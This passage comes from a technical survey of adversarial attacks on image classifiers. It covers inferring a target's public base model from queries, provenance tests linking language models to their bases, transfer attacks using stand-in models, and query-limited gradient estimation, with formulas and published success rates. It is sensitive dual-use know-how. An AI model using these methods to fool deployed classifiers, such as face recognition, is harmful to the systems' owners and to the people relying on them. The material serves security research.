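| 10 | 140 | 95.24% | 32 of 126 |
| 20 | 280 | 97.62% | 97 of 126 |
| 50 | 700 | 100% | 125 of 126 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 100% | 126 of 126 |

The totals include both images of every pair. An attacker who built the pairs for all seven candidates from the same photographs could submit each photograph once, which would cut 700 queries to 400. The number of queries would still grow with the number of candidates, because each candidate needs its own set of synthetic images. Testing 57 candidates with 50 pairs each would take 5,700 queries by the paper's counting method.

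Most errors come from pairs that match by accident. The target must label even images that fit none of its classes, and it may give many of them the same label. Accidental matches are common when there are only two classes. Pairs made for VGG19 matched 66%, 76% and 86% of the time on three dog-or-cat classifiers derived from VGG16, but only 13%, 4% and 8% of the time on three 100-class models also derived from VGG16.

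The stricter rule in the table deals with this by ignoring matches with the most common label and requiring at least seven others. The researchers calculated that a target that assigned its inputs to classes at random would produce seven such matches less than 1% of the time. Every identification that passed the rule was correct, even when the starting photographs were replaced with random noise. Without the rule, using noise lowered accuracy to 65.08% at 100 pairs. But the rule only excludes targets that behave randomly. It doesn't test whether a different base would explain the matches equally well, so the perfect record is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that other identifications will be correct.

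The test is less reliable when the true base isn't among the candidates. For 18 models fine-tuned from GoogLeNet, which the attacker didn't have, it correctly rejected every candidate in 13 cases and matched the other five models to a wrong base. It also matched five of 36 models trained from scratch to a base.

In the basic experiment, the attacker knew how many layers the owner had copied. When the attacker had to work this out too, the test still identified all 126 models if the owner had discarded the last block of the base's layers, but only 83 if the owner had discarded the last two blocks. Chen's group explain that x′ has to look a lot like a photograph to match that photograph's output at an early layer, so any model may give the two the same label.

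Closely related bases are harder to tell apart. In another trial, the candidates were three public models and a tampered copy of each, made by further training. The test identified the correct base for 19 of 27 models built from the tampered copies and 15 of 27 built from the originals. These errors matter to somebody tracing a compromised model, but probably less to an attacker making adversarial examples, because a base and a lightly retrained copy of it are likely to compute similar features.

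Chen's group used the identified base to train better copies of the target and left adversarial examples for later work. The evidence that identifying the base leads to successful misclassification therefore comes from Wang's three tutorial models, which all had frozen layers and available confidence values.

### Testing whether one language model derives from another

Since 2025, several groups have published tests that link a language model to its base. The groups mainly aim to enforce licences or find every model that inherited a known flaw, but some of the tests need only the access an ordinary user has.

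Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a target model derives from a suspected base. They give both models and a set of unrelated control models the same random prompts, each with no obvious next word, and compare only the first token (a word or piece of a word) that each model returns. They conclude that the target derives from the base if the two agree significantly more often than the target agrees with any control.

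The controls are needed because unrelated models also agree quite often. Suppose the target agrees with the suspected base on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 45%. Over T prompts, the standard test for a difference between two proportions gives

z = 0.05 / √(2 · 0.475 · 0.525 / T)

which is about 1.2 for 300 prompts and 3.9 for 3,000. A single comparison at the usual 5% level requires 1.64, so the same gap is inconclusive in the first case and clear in the second. But the gap may exist because the two models learned from similar data, and more prompts can't rule that out.

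The experiments show this trade-off. On a benchmark of 531 small models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall, the share of true derivations that the test found, from 56% to 77%. Precision, the share of its claims that were true, fell from 95% to 92%. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90% across that benchmark and a smaller one of larger models. Using 500 more informative prompts gave similar results. Poor controls reduced precision far more. With four controls picked at random, it fell below 10% on the 531-model benchmark.

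Unlike the image tests, this test can use the same prompts for every candidate base, so adding candidates doesn't require more queries to the target.

Comparing exact tokens can be unreliable because a deployed model may wrap each query in a chat format that the base wasn't trained on. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead, so that differences in wording don't matter. It selects 40 questions that the base gets wrong, preferably with high confidence, and that an unrelated model doesn't get wrong in the same way. A long run of shared mistakes is hard to explain without shared ancestry, whereas many good models give the same correct answers. Each question goes to the target with its options in four different orders, which makes 160 queries after a short calibration.

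Zhang and colleagues report the probability that a test ranks a random related pair above a random unrelated one, where 0.5 is chance. When bases without instruction training were queried in plain format and many of the targets in chat formats, *Stemma* scored 0.964 and Nikolić's test 0.461. When both sides used plain prompts, Nikolić's test scored 0.988 and *Stemma* 0.965. *Stemma*'s advantage in overall ranking therefore comes from handling mismatched formats. It also finds more true relatives when false alarms are limited to 1%.

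Two other tests need information that an outside attacker rarely has. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the base's training data, because a model memorizes later data slightly better than earlier data. If the base's developer shuffled the data at random and the target assigns higher probability to text that the base saw later, the correlation is evidence that the target descends from the base. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two models directly. It pairs up their most similar internal units and checks whether the paired units sit in the same positions, which would be very unlikely if the networks had started from separate random weights.

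| Test | Needed from the suspected base | Needed from the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to prompts, plus answers from control models | Text answers | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scores for the next token | Text answers | Found 87.8% of related pairs at 1% false alarms |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, with queries | Training examples in order | Token probabilities, or estimates of them from its answers | p-value of at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of over 40 fine-tuned models |
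| Kuditipudi and colleagues, without queries | Training examples in order; the version for short texts also retrains the base's last phase | Text it has already produced | Needs a few hundred tokens with retraining, several hundred thousand without |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | Weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 |

Only the first two suit an attacker who faces a hidden model and has an ordinary public base. The training-order test is possible when a developer has published the training data in the order it was used, as with the Pythia and OLMo models in Kuditipudi's experiments. All the query-based results assume that the owner isn't trying to disguise the model.

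A very small p-value does not mean that two models are very similar. If the rank correlation between training order and the target's probabilities is only 0.02 over 100,000 examples, the test statistic is about 0.02 · √100,000, or 6.3. Chance would produce a value that large roughly once in ten billion tries. It is then practically certain that the target descends from the base, but the correlation is tiny and doesn't show whether an adversarial example for the base would work on the target.

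### How far full retraining moves the internal outputs

When the owner retrains every layer, the target no longer contains an exact copy of any part of the base. But the target started from the base's weights, so the attacker's concern is how far its internal outputs have drifted from the base's.

Let r_k be the distance between the outputs of layer k in the base and in the fine-tuned model for the same image. Two things contribute to it. The layer receives an input that has already drifted, and it can stretch that difference by some factor, at most ℓ_k. Its own weights have also changed, which would move its output by up to δ_k even if the input were the same. Adding the two gives

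r_k ≤ ℓ_k · r_{k−1} + δ_k

If δ_k = 0.1 and ℓ_k = 1.2 for every layer (invented values), the bound is 0.1 after the first layer, 0.74 after the fifth and 2.6 after the tenth. Small changes in each layer can therefore add up to a large drift in the deep features that work best for the attack when frozen. Early layers may drift less, but they are harder to match.

Drift affects targeted and untargeted attacks differently. A targeted attack has to bring the image's features close to those of a particular picture, and a drift of r in each image can add 2r to the distance that remains. An untargeted attack pushes the features away from where they were. If it moves them by A on the base, they still move by at least A − 2r on the retrained model. With A = 20 and r = 3, they move by at least 14. The features might still not cross a class boundary, which would leave the label unchanged, but the attack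 doesn't have to bring them to a particular point. On Wang's fully retrained flower model, where the targeted attack almost never worked, more than a third of the untargeted attempts succeeded.

Chen's group measured the effect of drift indirectly by repeating their test on models with one to five blocks of layers retrained. Accuracy generally fell as they retrained more blocks. The results became much less clear-cut for ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 than for AlexNet and the VGG networks. The researchers suspect that batch normalisation is the cause, because only the first three contain it.

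A batch-normalisation layer rescales each value z that passes through it. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it computes

y = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

Training updates γ and β like other weights, while μ and σ are running records of the mean and spread of z in the training data. If the base stored μ = 2 and σ = 1, and the private images give μ = 3 and σ = 2, then with γ = 1 and β = 0 the output for an input of 4 falls from 2 to 0.5, although no weight has changed. A low learning rate doesn't prevent this, because μ and σ are computed from the data.

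This can't be the whole explanation. PyTorch's ants-and-bees tutorial uses ResNet18 by default, and Wang's targeted attack was almost as successful on the fully retrained version as on the frozen one. Photographs of insects resemble the everyday photographs ResNet18 was trained on, so the stored means and spreads may hardly have changed. Chen's models included classifiers of handwritten digits, whose means and spreads probably changed a lot.

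The number of retrained layers is also a poor guide by itself. When Chen's group retrained four or five blocks, they cut the learning rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ to keep training stable. They think the smaller weight changes may explain why the test sometimes did better than with fewer blocks retrained. Wang's two fully retrained models fit this explanation, since the one that resisted the attack had trained for longer and in larger steps.

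Language models can still show traces of their base after a great deal of further training. Zhu and colleagues tested Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the number used in its original training. Llemma's weights still unmistakably matched Llama 2's. In Nikolić's benchmarks, the model whose answers best matched the target's was its true base in 93% and 89% of cases.

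Full retraining may also become less common as bases grow. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, say that owners usually retrain every weight only in small models, and that updating some of the weights is more practical in large ones. One popular method, LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix and adds a small trained correction to it. The attacker then has an exact copy of most of the target's weights, but the corrections still shift the output of every layer they are added to, so δ_k in the formula above can be nonzero even though the original weights are frozen.

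### Attacks on fully retrained models

The published success rates for targeted attacks on fully retrained models range from about 1% to more than 80%. The lowest rate was on Wang's flower model, and the highest were on the ants-and-bees model and on the six retrained encoders that Lei and colleagues attacked.

Most differences between these tests favour the higher figures. The flower model had 102 classes and long training, while the ants-and-bees model had two classes and light training, and Lei's datasets had ten classes each. The exception is that the attack on the ants-and-bees model worked under a tighter bound, a DSSIM of 0.001 against 0.003 for flowers. The results show that thorough retraining can defeat a targeted attack, but an owner can't count on light retraining to do so. There is no good estimate for cases in between, because none of these experiments varied the amount of retraining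 while keeping the task and the bound fixed.

An attacker who can make some queries may not need such an estimate. With Chen's paired images, the attacker can check whether two images with matching features in the base get the same label from the target, which is nearly what a targeted attack tests. If most pairs for a deep layer get matching labels, and those labels vary from pair to pair, the drift is probably small enough for a layer-matching attack to have a chance. Chen's group didn't try this, and it would overstate the attack's chances, because their synthetic images can change without limit while an adversarial example has to stay close to the original.

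Other research supports the view that weaknesses often outlast fine-tuning. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which adversarial examples made on a pre-trained vision model often worked on its fine-tuned versions. In the paper's own experiments on language models, adversarial inputs made on a target's public base were significantly more likely to work on the target than those made on unrelated public models.

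## Transfer from an independently trained public model

An independently trained classifier for the target's task shares no weights with the target, so the attacker has no copied layer to match. Adversarial examples made on such a classifier still often fool the target. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) state that an adversarial example x′ transfers exactly when one of the target's class boundaries also lies between x′ and the original image x.

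The training data, the learning algorithm and the random starting weights determine where a model's boundary lies. Two models for the same task usually have similar data and algorithms, which makes their boundaries more alike. Where the data is sparse, the boundary depends largely on the starting weights, which differ between models. The attacker needs x′ to cross a boundary that comes from the task rather than from one model's starting weights.

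### How a step on one model raises the loss of another

Write u for the input gradient of the stand-in's loss at x, and v for that of the target's loss. The attacker looks for a change δ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, that raises the stand-in's loss as much as possible. For small changes,

L(g, x + δ, y) ≈ L(g, x, y) + δ · u

A dot product with a vector of limited length is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the best change is δ = ε · u / ‖u‖₂. Adding this δ to the image raises the target's loss by about

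δ · v = ε · (u · v) / ‖u‖₂ = ε · ‖v‖₂ · cos θ

where cos θ is the gradient similarity. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result. The length of the stand-in's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. An attacker with the target's own weights would gain ε‖v‖₂, so cos θ is the fraction of that gain that a transfer attack keeps. Under an ℓ∞ bound the best change is ε · sign(u), and the gain is ε · sign(u) · v, which is at most ε‖v‖₁.

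For an invented two-pixel image, suppose u = (1, 0) and v = (3, 4). Then ‖v‖₂ = 5 and cos θ = 0.6, so a step of length 0.1 along u adds 0.1 · 5 · 0.6 = 0.3 to the target's loss. Suppose also that the target has two classes and is 80% confident in the right one, so its loss starts at −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Its label flips once the loss passes −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The transfer attack, which steps along u, raises the loss to 0.52 and leaves the target 59% confident in the right class. The same step along v would raise the loss to 0.72 and succeed. To flip the label, the attacker needs a step of about 0.157 along u, compared with 0.094 along v.

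### Where the linear approximation breaks

Transfer attacks work much better on large image classifiers than this formula predicts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured the gradient similarity between five public ImageNet models on 100 images and found averages of 0.01 to 0.04. At 0.02, by the formula, the attacker would need a step 50 times as long as one computed on the target. Yet when the researchers made untargeted adversarial examples on one of the five models, the other four classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly.

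The similarities are tiny but probably not due to chance. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.003.

These attacks went well beyond the small steps that gradient similarity describes. They took 100 steps, recomputed the gradient at each, and changed pixel values by a root-mean-square average of about 23 out of 255, much more than the 8/255 per pixel of recent work. When the researchers kept the average change below 2, the other models still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. Random noise of about the same size as the 23-point change left every model at least 66% accurate, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

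Liu and colleagues also moved away from one image along VGG-16's gradient and recorded ResNet-152's answers. The answer turned wrong, then right again, and switched several more times before it stayed wrong, whereas the formula predicts a steady rise in loss. For another image, they plotted the five models' boundaries on a plane containing VGG-16's gradient direction, and the boundaries lay close together. So the steepest direction at x can differ between two models even if both stop giving the right label at roughly the same distance from x.

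The approximation holds over longer distances, as Demontis and colleagues point out, when the target's function is linear or curves only slightly.

### Which stand-ins transfer well

Demontis and colleagues name three factors that govern transfer. One is ‖v‖, the size of the target's gradient, which the attacker can't influence: a target with large gradients is easier to fool from any stand-in. Another is the gradient similarity. The last is how much the stand-in's loss would vary at the attack point if someone retrained the stand-in on a fresh sample D of the same kind of data:

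V(x, y) = E_D[L(g_D, x, y)²] − (E_D[L(g_D, x, y)])²

If V is large, the high-loss point the attacker found may exist only because of one particular training set, and the target probably doesn't have that point.

To test this, they trained classifiers to tell a handwritten 8 from a 9. The target was trained on 5,900 images and the stand-in on 5,900 different ones, and the attacker never queried the target. For each learning algorithm, they compared a complex model with a simpler one regularised more strongly (penalised during training so that it learned a smoother function). Attacks made with the simpler stand-ins transferred better on average, and did about as well when the stand-ins had only 20% of their training data. Tests on Android malware gave similar results. Transfer attacks also tended to come closer to matching attacks with full access when the two models' gradients were more similar.

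Those were small models, none with more than two hidden layers. Miller and Vosoughi (2020) provide supporting evidence for deep image networks in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*. They saved a copy of each stand-in after every pass through the training data and attacked the copies. On CIFAR-10, a momentum attack made on a fully trained ResNet18 reduced a GoogLeNet target's accuracy to 26.64%. The same attack made on an earlier copy of ResNet18 reduced it to 5.62%. The gains on ImageNet were mostly smaller, and with MobileNetV2 as the stand-in, the earlier copy sometimes did slightly worse.

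The early copy classifies less accurately but is a smoother function. Miller and Vosoughi picked the best copy after seeing the results. For most attacks, though, the same copy was best against every target, so an attacker could choose it by testing on other models.

In *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) trained a stand-in purely so that attacks made on it would transfer to other models. They attacked it, fed the resulting images to eight other models, and adjusted the stand-in's weights to raise those models' losses. On CIFAR-10, its adversarial examples fooled new target models considerably more often than those of earlier methods.

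A downloaded public model is normally the finished version, so both methods require training and suitable data. Sitawarin's group rule out such training for their attacker, who must rely on choosing well among the available models. The choice matters a great deal. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, 2023) found that a transfer attack from a randomly picked stand-in can do far worse than a query-based attack, and proposed using a few queries to choose the stand-in.

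### Correcting the attack instead of the stand-in

The attacker can also choose how to compute adversarial examples on the stand-in. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), examples from the single-step fast gradient sign method transferred most often and those from an iterative method least often, although iterative methods are stronger against a model the attacker holds. This is probably because each extra step fits the perturbation more closely to details of the stand-in that the target lacks. Later methods try to keep the strength of iterative attacks while improving transfer.

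Momentum makes each step depend on the gradients of earlier steps:

m ← μ · m + ∇ₓL(g, x′, y) / ‖∇ₓL(g, x′, y)‖₁, then x′ ← x′ + α · sign(m)

Here α is the step size and μ sets how slowly old gradients fade. Keeping old gradients helps the attack move past small local peaks in the stand-in's loss. Input variation transforms the image during the attack, so the change has to work on several versions of the picture. Feature-level losses, such as the one Arakelyan and colleagues used on base models, make the attack depend less on the decision boundaries set by the stand-in's last layer. The intermediate-level attack, which uses such a loss, starts from a finished adversarial example and enlarges its effect at a chosen layer.

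Miller and Vosoughi tried several of these methods from the same ResNet18 against the same GoogLeNet. A plain iterative attack reduced the target's accuracy to 35.42%, adding momentum reduced it to 26.64%, and the intermediate-level attack reduced it to 16.76%. But the plain attack on the earlier copy of ResNet18 reduced it to 5.61%, so the better stand-in helped more than the better algorithm. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly criticizes current benchmarks because, under a permissive test, a well-chosen stand-in can produce a high success rate by itself, which overstates how well the attack transfers.

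### Several stand-ins, and the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks

An adversarial example that fools several models at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any of them. Liu and colleagues built their attack on this idea. If stand-in i gives the attacker's chosen class t a probability pᵢ(t | x′), the attack minimises

−log Σᵢ αᵢ · pᵢ(t | x′)

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. They used four of their five ImageNet models as stand-ins, with equal weights, and tested on the fifth.

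| Goal | Stand-ins | Average pixel change | Result on a model the attack did not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | One | About 23 | 5–39% of images still classified correctly |
| Untargeted | Four | About 17 | 0–6% still classified correctly |
| Targeted | One | About 23 | 0–4% given the chosen class |
| Targeted | Four | About 30 | 11–46% given the chosen class |

With four stand-ins, the untargeted attack did better with a smaller change. The targeted attack also improved, but with a larger change. The larger change doesn't explain the improvement, because with one stand-in and a change of about 31, the target gave the chosen class at most 5% of the time.

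The rates range from 11% to 46% because some targets were more similar in architecture to the stand-ins than others. Three of the five models were ResNets, so a ResNet target always had two close relatives among the stand-ins, and the rates for those three were 38%, 43% and 46%. The rates for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no close relatives in the set, were 24% and 11%. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture should expect a rate nearer the lower figures. The test used only 100 images, so each percentage point represents one image.

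An untargeted attack can move x′ in any direction, as long as it leaves the region where the target gives the right label. A targeted attack is harder because x′ has to land in the region of one particular class, and the target must have that region in roughly the same place as the stand-in. In the slices that Liu and colleagues plotted, the models agreed closely on where the correct label ended, but they gave different labels further from the image, and no slice contained more than 21 of the 1,000 classes. When two models both misclassified an untargeted example made on VGG-16, they chose the same wrong class in 13% to 40% of cases, which is far above chance but too seldom to rely on.

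### Different training data or different labels

The stand-in and the target don't need to share training images. In the digit experiments by Demontis and colleagues they shared none, though all the images came from one collection. A public model's training data may differ more from the target's, since the photographs may come from other sources and the classes may not correspond.

Mismatched labels are a minor obstacle to an untargeted attack, because the attacker can raise the loss on whatever class the stand-in gives the clean image. For a targeted attack, the attacker has to pick the stand-in's class that is closest in meaning to the label wanted from the target. Liu and colleagues tested targeted examples on Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data they didn't know and whose labels differed from ImageNet's, and judged the results by eye. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to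 the picture for 76% of the examples made on four stand-ins and 57% of those made on VGG-16 alone. It returned labels close to the chosen class for only 18% and 2%, respectively. In one success, the attack had pushed an image of a dog sled towards "rose hip", and Clarifai labelled it with words such as cherry, branch and fruit.

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) tests a wider gap between the stand-in and the target. Its attack used four ImageNet models as stand-ins, changed each pixel by at most 10/255, and targeted models trained on different data to recognize different classes.

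| Target's task | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small images in 100 classes | 21.73% |
| Bird species | 29.15% |
| Aircraft models | 36.87% |
| Car models | 46.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.96% |
| STL-10, photographs in ten classes | 68.94% |
| Street-view house numbers | 85.85% |

House numbers look least like ImageNet photographs, and the attack hurt that target least. But resemblance can't be the only factor, since STL-10 consists of everyday photographs and its model also stayed fairly accurate. The three targets that stayed above 50% accuracy all have ten classes, while the others have 100 or more. When a model has many similar classes, every image is probably close to a decision boundary. The targets also differ in accuracy without an attack, so the ranking is only approximate.

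### Adversarially trained models as stand-ins

Adversarial training is a common defence. The owner trains the model on adversarial examples made against it as training proceeds, and so looks for weights that minimise the average over the training data of

max L(g, x + δ, y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An adversarially trained model is harder to fool directly. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested whether it is also a better stand-in. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. To test transfer, they used four small architectures as stand-ins and eight large ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version.

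They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel by at most 16/255. Their attack combines momentum with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a series of images that brighten from black to the actual picture. The next table gives the targets' average accuracy. The averages for clean images were calculated from the results for each model.

| | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
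|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.28% | 64.32% |
| Examples from standard stand-ins | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Examples from adversarially trained stand-ins | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Against a robust target, changing the stand-in from a standard to a robust model cut the target's accuracy from 48.09% to 13.16%. Against a standard target, the robust stand-in's advantage was much smaller. Awad and colleagues stress that robust models are most effective against each other, but part of this effect comes from the robust targets' lower starting accuracy, since robust stand-ins lowered accuracy by about 51 percentage points in both groups of targets.

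Robust surrogates lose their advantage over standard ones when the target is a standard model from the same family. Adversarial examples made with a standard DenseNet121 reduced a standard DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.45%, while those made with the robust version reduced it to 11.95%. The same reversal occurred in the EfficientNet and vision transformer families.

Awad and colleagues think adversarial training makes models rely more on the parts of an object, which other models also use, and less on fine texture. In their example, the robust model identified an ostrich by its head, body and legs, while the standard model used feathers and background. This fits the earlier findings on smooth stand-ins, but a few pictures can't establish their explanation. The adversarially trained models were also only mildly robust, because training allowed changes of 2/255, an eighth of what the attack used.

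A more robust stand-in is not necessarily a better one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard test with full access to the weights, and divides them into ten bands. The correlation between this robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, which is weak evidence in either direction with only ten bands. This is compatible with the result from Awad's group, which compared robust models with undefended ones rather than defended models with each other. Some adversarial training may help a stand-in a lot even if more of it doesn't help further.

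### Whether an attacker can tell which example will transfer

An attacker who may submit only one image needs to know whether that image will work, but a success rate describes a large batch. Katzir and Elovici tested how well an attacker can predict this when they know the target's architecture, algorithm and training data, and lack only its weights.

One experiment used a VGG19 stand-in and 100 targets, all trained on CIFAR-10. The targets differed from the stand-in only in their random starting weights. The stand-in was used to make 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 images. On average, an example fooled 36% of the targets, and 23% of the targets gave the same wrong class as the stand-in. With small networks for handwritten digits, the averages were only 8% and 2%. Examples that fooled every target were extremely rare in both cases.

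They then added a second stand-in, again different only in its starting weights, and made a matching set of examples on it. For each pair, they checked whether the two examples had the same outcome on the targets. Agreement was about 80%, but mostly because many examples failed on every target. When they left out the examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted transfer and 14% for targeted. So even an attacker who rebuilds the target almost exactly can't rely on a single lab test to predict whether an attack will work.

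From this, Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting whether a given example will transfer is "practically impossible" and that the danger to real systems is much lower than most researchers believe. The experiments support a weaker claim, because their method produces examples that lie very close to the stand-in's boundary, where a slight difference between models changes the outcome. Attacks transfer more often when they use the whole perturbation bound to get well past the boundary, and their results may be more predictable too.

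Katzir and Elovici's digit results show that some images are much better starting points than others. The share of target models that an example fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all examples, but an average of only 0.02 among examples made from the same image. An attacker could therefore improve the chance of success by testing many images on several models and keeping the most promising. This works less well if the real target is a different kind of model. An example's success against random forests, which classify by the votes of many decision trees, had a correlation of only 0.24 with its success against the neural networks.

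The remaining uncertainty matters more when failure has serious consequences. If each attempt had an independent 36% chance of success, an attacker would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.64⁵). That is good enough against a service that doesn't block attackers after failed attempts. But Katzir and Elovici give the example of a person trying to get past face recognition at an airport, for whom even an 80% chance is too low because one failure would get them caught.

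### Similar functions in place of shared weights

An attacker using an independently trained stand-in can measure only how thoroughly the attack image x′ fools the stand-in, which is indirect evidence about the target. If the target instead contains frozen layers from a public base model, the attacker can measure how closely those layers' outputs for x′ match their outputs for a chosen picture, without contacting the target.

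The difference between using the target's own base model and using an independently trained one is largest for targeted attacks. Wang's group used only the face model's own base as a stand-in and got the face model to identify the person they chose 92.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues used one independent stand-in and a change they did not try to hide, and got the class they chose at most 4% of the time. The studies used different tasks and measures of distance, but not different enough to explain the gap. For untargeted attacks, it is often enough for the stand-in and the target to have similar decision boundaries.

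Heavy retraining can defeat layer matching, but it doesn't protect in the same way against an independently trained stand-in. The better the retrained model learns its task, the more its decision boundaries may resemble those of other models that have learned it.

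## What limited queries can achieve without a public model

An attacker without a stand-in has to learn everything about the target from its outputs. The value of a stand-in is the number of queries it saves compared with such an attack.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Under score feedback, the attacker can measure how the target's loss L depends on a single pixel value by nudging it up and down by a small amount σ and comparing the two results:

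∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + σeᵢ) − L(x − σeᵢ)] / 2σ

Here eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, and each takes two queries, so one gradient requires 301,056 queries. An iterative attack needs a new gradient at every step.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues changed all the pixels at once by random amounts. Let P(t | x) be the target's confidence in the attacker's chosen class t, and let u be a vector of independent standard normal values. The method, natural evolution strategies (NES), rests on the identity

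∇ₓ E[P(t | x + σu)] = (1/σ) · E[P(t | x + σu) · u]

The left side is the gradient of the average confidence over noisy copies of the image, which is close to the ordinary gradient when σ is small. The right side contains no derivatives, only confidence values that the target returns and noise that the attacker chose. With n noise vectors, each used once as it is and once reversed, the estimate is

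ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [P(t | x + σuᵢ) − P(t | x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Each bracket measures how steeply the confidence rises along uᵢ, and the sum gives more weight to the steeper directions. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent using the sign of ĝ instead of the true gradient's.

A short derivation shows how accurate such an estimate can be. Suppose the attacker measures the slope along q random directions, all at right angles to each other. This gives the projection of the true gradient v onto the space those directions span, and no information about the rest of v. The squared cosine between v and its projection is the share of ‖v‖² that lies in that space. If the attacker had a full set of d directions, the shares would add up to 1, and because the directions are random, each has an expected share of 1/d. So for q directions

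E[cos²θ] = q/d

For q = 100 and d = 150,528, the ratio q/d is 0.00066, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.026. Two-sided differences along 100 directions require 200 queries. The vectors in NES aren't exactly at right angles, but in so many dimensions they are close enough that the result hardly changes.

The same formula estimates how many queries it would take to match a stand-in's gradient. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured average cosine similarities of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of public ImageNet models. To get the same similarity from queries, an attacker would need between 15 and 241 random directions, or 30 to 482 queries, for every gradient.

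### Why a rough estimate is enough

Ilyas and colleagues tested their attack on InceptionV3, a public ImageNet classifier that they treated as hidden. They picked 1,000 images and a random wrong class for each, and let every pixel value change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack produced the chosen class for 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. That median is about 2% of the 536,406 queries needed to estimate a single gradient one coordinate at a time for InceptionV3's 299 × 299 pixel images.

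This is possible partly because the information from successive estimates adds up. If the gradient stayed the same throughout the attack, 11,550 queries would measure 5,775 of the 268,203 dimensions and give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.15. The perturbation bound also allows a large total change. Changing every value by 0.05 moves the image a straight-line distance of 0.05 · √268,203, or about 26. At a cosine of 0.15, the image still moves about 3.8 along the true gradient, which is enough for any image whose label would flip within that distance.

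Measuring slopes also takes far fewer queries than guessing directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a random direction has a cosine of 0.1 or more with the gradient about once in 66 million tries. Adding up 31 random directions, each weighted by the slope measured along it, gives about the same cosine.

Under an ℓ∞ bound, the attacker needs only the signs of some gradient values. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time with the correct signs for only the largest 20–30% of gradient values.

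An attacker can save more queries by changing blocks of neighbouring pixels together, since their gradients are often similar. Suppose the block patterns span a k-dimensional space that contains a share s of the gradient's squared length. Then q random directions within that space give an expected squared cosine of s · q/k. If, for illustration, k = 6,000 and s = 0.2, 100 directions give a cosine of about 0.058, more than twice the cosine for unrestricted directions. The restriction helps whenever s is greater than k/d, which is only 4% here.

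### Random search

An attacker with score feedback can also work without estimating the gradient, by trying changes and keeping those that help. Square Attack, published in 2020, is the best-known method of this kind. Under an ℓ∞ bound of ε, it starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, with every value moved up or down by the full ε. At each step it picks a random square and sets each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε relative to the original image. It then queries the target once and keeps the change only if it brought the target closer to an error. The squares shrink as the attack goes on, so early steps make big changes and later ones refine them.

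The method uses one query per step and always perturbs the input by the full amount allowed. It can also make progress where the loss is too jagged for gradients to be useful. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that gradient-free searches designed for this task can clearly outperform gradient estimation, although attacks that simply applied standard search heuristics used more queries.

### When the target hides its scores

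Ilyas and colleagues studied three settings. The attacker sees scores for all classes in the query-limited setting, scores for only the top k classes in the partial-information setting, and labels without scores in the label-only setting.

With partial information, the attack starts from a picture of the chosen class rather than the original image, because the chosen class probably isn't in the original's top k and so has no visible score. It then alternates between pulling the image as close to the original as it can while keeping the chosen class in the top k, and using NES to raise the confidence in that class again. The allowed distance from the original starts at 0.5 per pixel and shrinks until it reaches the perturbation bound.

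When the target returns only labels, the attack estimates a confidence score itself. It makes 50 copies of the current image, adds small random noise to each, and uses the fraction that the target labels as the chosen class. If 30 of the 50 copies get that label, the score is 0.6. The attack then proceeds as before.

| Setting | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
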